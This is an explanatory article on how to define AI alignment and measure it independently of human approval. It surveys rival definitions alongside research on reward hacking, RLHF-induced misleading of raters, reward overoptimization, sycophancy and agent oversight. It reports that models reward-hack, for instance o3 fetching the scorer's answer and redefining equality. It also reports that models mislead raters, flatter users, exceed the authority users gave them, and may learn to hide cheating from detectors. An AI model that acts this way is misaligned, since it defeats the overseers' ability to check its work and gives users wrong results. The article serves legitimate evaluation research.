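# Measuring AI alignment without relying on human approval: definitions, tests and evidence

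## Deciding what "aligned" is to mean before measuring it

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act in accordance with what people intend or value. In 1960, before the term was in use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really desire. The term appears in the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from the Future of Life Institute, and was common by 2020, according to *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning. Today researchers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

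Most judgements about how aligned a model is are based on human approval. People rate its outputs, or a second model trained on such ratings does. Anyone who wants to measure alignment in some other way first has to say what the system is supposed to be aligned with. Researchers do not agree on this alignment target.

For example, a programmer has a half-written function that calculates shipping prices, and twelve tests for it, each with an order and the price the function should return. The programmer tells a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to make the tests pass. The agent adds twelve lines, each of which returns the expected price for one of the test orders. Every other order gets a price of zero. Programmers call this special-casing. The programmer sees that all twelve tests pass and approves.

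Real cases come close to this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's o3 model behaved on programming tasks. When asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, already calculated by the scoring software, and returned it. On another task, it redefined the equality sign so that any answer would match the correct one when the scorer compared them.

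### Policies, rewards and proxies

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software samples one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An agent produces commands the same way it produces prose. A system's policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. For a language model, the policy is the set of next-token probabilities for every text it could be given.

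Developers first train the model to predict the next word of text from the internet. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Desired behaviors*, OpenAI researchers said this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and they blamed the difference for made-up facts and ignored instructions. So developers train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a reward function scores the result, and training adjusts the model to get higher scores. For a coding task, the reward function can be a short program that gives one point if all the tests pass and zero if they don't, so the special-casing agent gets the point.

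Nobody can write such a program for "a good answer to a medical question". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward function from ratings. People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to many of these choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores it gives to answers A and B, the chance that a person prefers A is usually modelled as 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as.

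The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that can't be measured. The score stands in for people's approval, which itself stands in for what they wanted. In the shipping example, the twelve tests stand in for correct prices, and the programmer's glance at the green ticks stands in for an inspection of the code. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that the best outcome by a proxy that is almost right can be disastrous by the true objective. In his example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

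Calling the tests a proxy presupposes that we know what they are a proxy for. The candidates give different answers about the twelve lines.

### What the rival definitions make of the twelve lines

Intent alignment is a narrow and influential definition under which a system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers motive but leaves out knowledge and skill, so an aligned system may still misread a request or overlook a side effect.

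Under intent alignment, the same twelve lines in the shipping example could come from an aligned or a misaligned agent. If the agent thought the programmer only wanted the tests to pass, because the programmer seemed to want a placeholder, it is aligned but mistaken. If it understood that the programmer wanted working prices and special-cased the tests anyway because its training rewarded passing tests (researchers call this reward-seeking), it is misaligned.

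METR tried to tell such cases apart by asking o3, after it had produced its plan to fetch the scorer's own answer, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions did fit. The ten answers make an innocent misunderstanding hard to believe for that task. But because they were given afterwards, they show only that the model could classify the plan as unwanted, not that this classification played any part when it wrote the code. The word "trying" raises another difficulty, because we can't simply infer a network's motive from the objective that shaped it. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, but many people don't want children.

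Gabriel's paper has a longer list of six things an AI system might follow, which he distinguishes mostly for the simple case of one person and one agent.

| Target | The agent does... | Verdict on the twelve lines |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I instruct it to do | Aligned: the tests pass, as ordered |
| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | Misaligned: the programmer meant the prices to be right |
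| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour reveals I prefer | Unclear: accepting green ticks unread fits a wish for ticks and a wish for prices |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if rational and informed | Misaligned, unless the programmer only needs a demonstration by noon |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for me | Misaligned in most cases, even if the programmer asked for special-casing |
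| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Depends on whom the wrong prices reach, and on whether the agent concealed what it did |

Gabriel considers a series of possible targets for alignment, moving from each to the next by raising an objection. An AI that follows instructions literally may give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed, or harmful to other people. Revealed preferences can be collected as data, but any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions, so the data do not single one out. They also cover only situations people have actually been in, which leaves out most emergencies. And people choose things that harm them, or have learned to want little because they never had much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging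 consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, and gives the example of someone who clicks on a link without benefiting from it. A person's interests are a better guide, but stealing may be in someone's interest. Finally, values can combine the other targets, for instance by letting people direct the agent as they like unless somebody else gets hurt, but this leaves open which values to use and who picks them.

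The table lists different standards, which don't form a scale from lax to strict. If a programmer knowingly orders a hack and the agent complies, the agent passes on instructions and intentions but quite possibly fails on interests. One evaluator could report that an agent follows instructions perfectly while another reports that the same agent completely frustrates intentions, and both could be right.

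### Disagreement about what is being aligned

So far we have called the thing to be aligned "the agent" without specifying what that means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between the thing being aligned, x, and its target, y, and that researchers differ over both. They distinguish three concepts.

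*Task reliability* means that the AI system does what we want it to do, and the system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Here x is locally measurable behaviour, and y is what the developers intend. The twelve lines fail because they price almost every order wrongly. But an agent that tried honestly and got the tariff for Norway wrong also falls short, so the concept does not distinguish cheating from honest mistakes.

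*Social judiciousness* concerns deployed AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. A system is misaligned in this sense if its outputs, in the contexts where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen social trends that are undesirable by some external normative standard. Inspecting the twelve lines could not show whether the agent meets this definition, because one shop's broken price calculator is not a social trend. If thousands of firms ship code that nobody has read, that might be such a trend, and the agent could then be misaligned even if all its users were content.

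*Takeover avoidance* comes from the fear that future systems, more capable than people, might pursue their own objectives and escape human control. In this sense a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and x is whatever the system optimises for. The incident would matter here as possible evidence of a system that pursues its score against the known wishes of the people who set the task, while the shipping prices hardly matter. Since the feared systems do not yet exist in the form the theory describes, researchers in this tradition study stand-ins, such as the apparent preferences of present models. Jha and colleagues want researchers to label these stand-ins as proxies.

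A change that improves alignment under one of the three concepts can worsen it under another. Suppose a developer trains a second model to detect special-casing and penalises the agent for each case it finds. Task reliability probably improves, but METR warn that the penalty also rewards cheating too subtle for the second model to catch. For someone worried about takeover, a system that has learned to hide its cheating is worse than one that cheats openly. Jha and colleagues give the example of training that reduces false statements, which helps against misinformation but, by making the model more competent, may also help a misaligned one to scheme.

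They also distinguish positive alignment, which means that everything the system does is something we want, from negative alignment, which means that it does nothing we don't want. The two are logically equivalent by contraposition, but in practice people check them over different sets of acts. The programmer checks the positive version by running twelve tests. Checking the negative version would mean thinking of deleted tests, altered scoring scripts, leaked passwords and everything else an agent with access to the files could do, so a good score on the twelve tests is only weak evidence of negative alignment.

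Jha and colleagues argue that the differences between concepts of alignment matter in practice. An audit for demographic bias will not reveal whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and somebody who commissions "an alignment audit" may get either kind of audit. They concede that some work serves all the concepts, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. Their argument still seems right, because it needs only a few cases where the concepts call for different tests.

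It is also unclear whose intentions or values belong in y. The programmer has an employer, and the employer has customers. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, which studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another. He locates misalignment along three axes: how well the system's formal objective captures the principal's goal, how much the principal can see and verify, and who counts as a principal. A system could do well on the first two and still serve one group while harming another. For example, if the employer is paid per finished ticket, special-casing may benefit the employer but harm its customers.

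LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, and that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. An evaluator can accept the need to ask "for whom" without accepting the conclusion about governance. His definition is less convenient for measurement in that it counts an information gap between principal and system as a source of the alignment problem even when the objective is perfect. It is better to measure whether the agent can be checked separately from whether it did the wrong thing, because the two problems call for different remedies.

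### Why the target will not hold still

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined. Its starting point is that nobody can observe an intention. An "intention" can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. In the shipping example, the programmer's instruction was to get the tests to pass, the broader goal was correct prices, the expected consequence was perhaps finishing before dinner, and what the programmer would have endorsed depends on what happens next. The agent satisfied only some of these.

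This looseness causes problems when people choose which meaning to use after seeing the outcome. Suppose the agent had worked honestly and written a function that follows the firm's tariff table exactly, but a month later the table turns out to contain an error that made customers pay too much. The programmer never intended that harm. If unintended harm is enough to prove misalignment, the agent was misaligned, and so is any system that ever contributes to a bad result. Misalignment then means failure in general, and no observation could count against a claim of it. The opposite error is to call an agent aligned because its work did no harm. If the shop drops the pricing feature before launch, the twelve lines harm no one, but that doesn't change what the agent did when it wrote them.

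Großmann gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which human researchers published in 2017. If an AI system had invented it in 2000, the system would have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, a criterion based on eventual consequences would reclassify the system as misaligned decades after it acted. Such a criterion also has no natural stopping point, and the verdict after ten years might be the opposite of the verdict after fifty. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what a person could have known at the time. He wants alignment judged the same way, against a target fixed in advance.

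Defining "aligned" in advance runs into three difficulties, which Großmann calls normative, epistemic and dynamic. The normative difficulty is that people's values conflict, and methods for combining them have known defects. Großmann cites results from social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, according to which no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once. He also shows how early researchers have to make choices about values. Researchers who wanted to remove sexism from a language system's word associations removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". This was sensible, but they could not have derived it from any statistic in the data.

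The epistemic difficulty is that even one person's wishes are hard to infer, and judging an action by its consequences may require knowledge that nobody has yet. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction.

The dynamic difficulty is that values change, and AI systems may be among the causes. Großmann calls this performative target shift. For example, programmers who have worked with coding agents for two years may stop reading code and come to mind special-casing less. An evaluator who then asks for their views will find the agents better aligned, even though the agents have not changed.

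Großmann's argument is very hard to rebut when the claim under test is that a system "is aligned with human values", without further specification. It has less force against narrower claims. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, though he adds that even then a general procedure for verifying them meets computational limits. He also notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR already classify unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not any harm follows. Because those definitions still contain the word "unintended", his objection does not apply to them only if somebody has written down the intention beforehand.

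Some researchers would give up a fixed target. McKinlay, De Vos, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, define value alignment as an ongoing process of identifying values, putting them into operation and recalibrating them between people and machines. Großmann finds this closer to his own view. The definition is plausible as a description of how organisations ought to behave, but it gives an evaluator nothing to test at a given time unless the process produces a dated version of what has been settled so far.

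### Letting a fair process choose

The best-known reply to the conflict of values is that nobody has to find the correct ones. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the task is to select principles fairly in a world where reasonable people disagree, rather than to identify the true moral theory. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) build on this by defining the proper target of alignment as whatever principles a fair process produces.

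They argue that two alternatives, alignment with human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" that some developers use, are incomplete because they give too little guidance to a system that works in many domains and affects many parties. For example, telling the shipping agent to be helpful does not settle whether it owes more to the programmer or to the customers. They also argue that both alternatives rest on the wrong kind of justification. A system's operation must be justified to everyone it affects, and "this is what the user intended" does not justify it to people other than the user.

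One candidate for such a process is the political philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. For coding agents, they would choose rules without knowing whether they would be the programmer with a deadline, the employer, or the customer with the wrong bill. Probably few of them would vote for undisclosed special-casing. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) notes the practical advantage that principles are easier for the public to understand and examine than a huge dataset of choices about particular cases.

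Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values. But he argues that we would then have to define a fair process instead of finding the right values, and that people would disagree about the process too, including who sits behind the veil and whether a majority suffices.

He is right that the disagreement survives, but it helps to move it to the fairness of the process. When the process ends, there is a text. Researchers can then investigate whether the agent keeps to that text while people still argue about whether those who ran the process were fair, provided the report states whose text it was.

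### What people would want if they knew everything

Another family of definitions uses idealised judgement, meaning what people would want or approve of if they had all the facts and reasoned well. Gabriel's informed preferences are one example. Another is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2004. He proposed, roughly, that an AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, so far as these wishes agree with one another.

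The programmer approved of the twelve lines without reading them, and would not have approved if informed. The definition is appealing because it explains what is wrong with the actual approval while keeping human wishes as the standard.

But nobody can compute the target, and faster computers would not help much. The fully informed programmer does not exist, so we only have data about the real one, whose behaviour, as Gabriel notes of revealed preferences, fits many different reward functions. To infer what people would do without their errors, we have to assume in advance which parts of their behaviour are errors, because observation does not tell us. Gabriel describes this as applying a corrective filter to the preferences we observe.

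There is also no agreed rule for what counts as an improvement in a person's judgement. Someone who hears the arguments in a different order may end up with different convictions, and we would need the standard we were looking for to call one route learning and the other manipulation. Full information would not remove bad aims either. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that perfect information and flawless reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harming oneself or others. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless ends, like devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they do not agree on which ends it permits. When the extrapolation has to cover everybody, their wishes may not cohere, and the definition then does not determine what counts as aligned.

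An evaluator can approximate the idea in a small way by showing the programmer the twelve lines, explaining what they do, and asking again. This is worth doing and will often change the answer. But the new answer is still a rating by a slightly better-informed person, and no one can say how far it is from the ideal.

### People can set the target without rating the outputs

Each of these definitions depends on human judgement somewhere, but that does not rule out measuring alignment without human approval. Approval is a judgement about whether a given output was good. People can also decide what the system is supposed to do, and they can do so without looking at any output.

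*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) draws a closely related distinction between procedures for deciding what AI should be aligned with and techniques for training a system towards it. RLHF and constitutional AI (training a model with feedback derived from a written list of principles) are training techniques and don't determine which values to train for, although writers often treat them as if they did. Experts could write the list of principles, or everyone affected could, and the training technique would be the same. Similarly, in RLHF, somebody has to decide what the raters should be rating for.

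RLHF makes the confusion easy because it uses human ratings to define what the model should aim at, then more ratings of the same kind to test whether it got there. If "aligned" means "approved", no approval can be mistaken, and the programmer's green ticks are enough to show that the model is aligned. If alignment is defined separately, approval can be checked against that definition, and it may turn out to be right most of the time.

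For the shipping function, the separation is easy. Before the agent starts, the firm writes down three requirements. The function must return the price in the tariff table for every valid order. The agent must not edit the tests or write code that recognises them. If it cannot do the job, it must report that. People use their judgment when they write these requirements, and checking the work afterwards doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A script can generate ten thousand new orders, compute each price from the table and compare it with the function's output, which will show that the agent's function returns zero nearly every time. Another script can search the code for the twelve test orders.

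They may have judged badly. The tariff table could be wrong, or the firm could have forgotten to forbid something. Any fault in a written target carries over into measurements against it, and those measurements show only whether the system conforms to the target, not whether it is good. But because the target is written down, others can find its faults.

The forum post *how to specify an alignment target* divides the work of producing a target into steps: a high-level idea such as helpfulness or obedience, then a detailed specification with as little ambiguity as possible, then a translation of the specification into a form that training can use. The detailed specification is where people can have a meaningful public argument. The translation is the last step where people influence the target, since everything after it could in theory run automatically. An evaluator should therefore test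 against the detailed specification, because testing against the translated version would miss any errors made in translation.

Specifications can also differ in the kind of information they are based on. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) compares collecting preferences, rules and values from the public. It defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". The claimed advantage of this definition is that researchers can ask people about choices they have actually made and the criteria they used. For example, the programmer can say what they look for in a colleague's code without having an opinion about the agent's code.

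### What a usable definition has to state

Jha and colleagues advise anyone who uses the word "alignment" to name the artifact and the metric. A measurement needs at least that much. A testable definition states the object and the target, as well as the range of situations and the tolerated error.

The object being measured might be a model's weights, the model together with its tools and instructions, or the whole service, including the people who review the model's work. A result for one may not apply to another. For example, special-casing that a reviewer always catches is a fault of the model but hardly one of the service.

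The target must be written down and dated before anyone looks at the behaviour, and it must name the people whose wishes it expresses.

The range of situations matters because a model may cheat far more often on some tasks than on others, so a cheating rate is meaningful only for specified tasks. Before o3's release, METR found that it cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks. On another collection the rate was more than 43 times higher, and on one task there it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that one reason may be that the model could see the entire scoring function in the second collection.

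Hardly any real system would pass a definition of alignment that tolerates no error. But at one violation in ten thousand tasks, an agent that handles a million tasks a day commits a hundred violations a day, which is why Großmann doubts that nearly perfect alignment is good enough at scale. The tolerance can be a frequency, like this one, or an amount of lost value. In a formal definition called ε-value alignment, for example, ε is the most value the system may lose, as measured by the intended reward function. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, the definition should limit the severity of failures as well as their frequency.

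For the coding agent, the resulting claim might be that this model, with these tools, will special-case or alter the tests without saying so in fewer than one in a thousand tasks where a user asks it to repair failing code whose tests it can read. This is a much more modest claim than "aligned with human values", but an evaluator could refute it. Supporting it at the usual 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tasks, drawn at random from the stated range, without a single violation.

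## Finding out how far human approval departs from the target

Once the alignment target is written down, an evaluator can check how often people approve of outputs that miss it. The evaluator needs tasks whose right answers have been established independently, like the shipping orders whose prices are in the tariff table. Raters judge a model's outputs as they normally would, without seeing the answers, and the evaluator then compares their verdicts with the answers. If developers later train the model on approval, the evaluator repeats the comparison with the new version. Raters should not know which version produced an output, and no rater should see the same question twice, since they may judge it better the second time.

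Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 40 + 20 = 60 approvals. After training on approval, the model still gets 50 right, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and raters now approve 60% of them. That makes 40 + 30 = 70 approvals. Approval has risen from 60% to 70% with no gain in accuracy.

A real improvement could have produced the same score. If raters had kept approving 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a model with 75 right answers out of 100 would also have received 70 approvals. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator needs to measure the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters approve) before and after training.

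### Training on approval with the answers hidden

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled experiment of this kind. It used two tasks and small models for the time, with about seven billion parameters. In the first task, the model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had already decided the correct answers. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

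For question answering, the researchers trained with two reward models: a task-specific one that predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few ratings to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how their raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned one point if it passed the two easiest tests.

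Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs produced before and after training, for 250 questions per task.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
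|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. If we treat it as constant, we can roughly estimate how many of the new approvals went to wrong outputs. An extra approval of a wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while an extra approval of a right one raises approval and lowers the error rate. The growth in mistaken approvals is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. For programming this is about 14 points, which is the entire gain in approval. For the task-specific reward it is about 11 points, more than the 6-point gain, so raters must also have approved fewer right answers.

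The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the earlier model's. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were tangled and hard to read, and they tended to pass the tests a rater would think of. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

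As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on true correctness. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than in the original run. Since only the reward had changed, the problem came from the original reward and not from reinforcement learning as such.

### An objection to the experiment

The question-answering results have since come into serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens, which they estimate left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never saw the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learns to give answers that sound correct.

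Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the model exploiting the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings, the task-specific setting or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the prompts.

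Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that truncation is common in popular training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. This is a fair description of many raters, but it does not explain why the model being trained should lack the passage too.

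The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot measure correctness, but poor evidence of how much this happens in well-run training. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists and has appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Anyone repeating the procedure should first confirm that the model receives enough information to answer the tasks.

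### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A reward model only stands in for people's approval, so there are two gaps to measure. The first is between the model's score and approval, and the second is between approval and the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the first gap.

Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

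To express how much optimisation has taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers comes to about 6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

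- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both depend on the proxy's size and data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, although the proxy's own score keeps rising. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would give only two thirds of the improvement at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

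Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In this setup, the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy worked no better than stopping training earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

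*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K reaches about log M, further optimisation brings no real improvement and risks making things worse. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation. Hiring more raters is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats to the safe limit on K, and doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons.

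A gold reward model is still a model of approval, so these curves leave out the second gap. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured the full gap between approval and correctness on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge in place of people. They trained a Gemini model to win the judge's approval and used the right answers only for measurement. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined, so nobody could have told when to stop training without the right answers.

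### Flattery

People also give high ratings for reasons unrelated to correctness. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid criticising them when disagreement would serve them better. In the two experiments on user preference in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a model that did not flatter them, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

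Many people prefer a sycophantic system even after trying alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their preference was therefore probably sincere, but based on something other than the quality of the advice.

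Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, set accuracy and ratings side by side. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions: to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic, or nothing in particular. On general knowledge questions all four versions scored 53–54%. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer on them, their accuracy spread out:

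| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. The ratings of the other three did not differ significantly, even though one kept to the truth 60% of the time and another 9% of the time.

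Accuracy and ratings came from different tasks, so the study does not show anyone preferring a false answer to a true one. The objective version may also have had a colder tone, and the instructions did not control for tone. If tone explains the ratings, developers may be able to fix the tone without giving up accuracy. Either way, the ratings would be a poor measure of accuracy.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which together with other changes probably weakened the main reward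 that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the company's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company followed the users' judgment and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's written target for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it, and the company relied on human approval instead.

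### Good conduct in chat, misconduct with tools

Raters mostly judge text, but an agent also moves money, deletes records and sends messages, and its actions can differ from what it writes. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on harmful requests, presenting each one as a plain chat message and in two versions with tools available. Models in all five families tested refused 44–76% of the chat messages but often failed to refuse the same requests as tool calls. A rater who saw only the chat replies would overestimate how well the agents behave.

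*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that raters can see harm in a chat reply more easily than harm in an agent's action. A harmful reply contains the harm, so anyone who reads it can see it. Whether deleting a record is harmful depends on whether the user gave permission, which the text may not show. The paper also reports that, in ordinary use, even frontier models exceed the authority users gave them. It concludes that no training can make agents safe and that limits must be enforced from outside the model. Its evidence covers only present methods, which is not enough to show that no training could work, but an evaluator can accept the point about what raters see without accepting that conclusion.

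Cheating in training may widen the gap between human approval and the target. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 observation by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which exploit their rewards can become more broadly misaligned. If a model picks up such habits in coding tasks, people who rate its conversation may never see them. Evaluators can check for this by posing each request both in conversation and as an agentic task, then comparing the replies with a log of what the agent did.

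### Giving the raters help

The usual reply is that raters need better tools. An AI assistant could look up evidence or criticise an answer. In a method called debate, two systems could argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Researchers have now tested each of these approaches.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the raters' majority verdict where it was unsure raised accuracy to 89.3%. Giving those raters the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence, they followed it too readily where it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the search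 results and quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Combining people with an AI model helped less on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, drew questions from nine datasets and found that the combination raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and an insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. Splitting a question into smaller ones did not help on the three datasets about detecting deception.

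Debate does better with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few laypeople know. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Judges who heard a single AI adviser argue for one answer, which might be wrong, did not improve. Weighted voting among several judges who had read the debates reached 65.3%. These are real gains, but each question had only two possible answers, and a single judge still picked the wrong one about 42% of the time after reading a debate.

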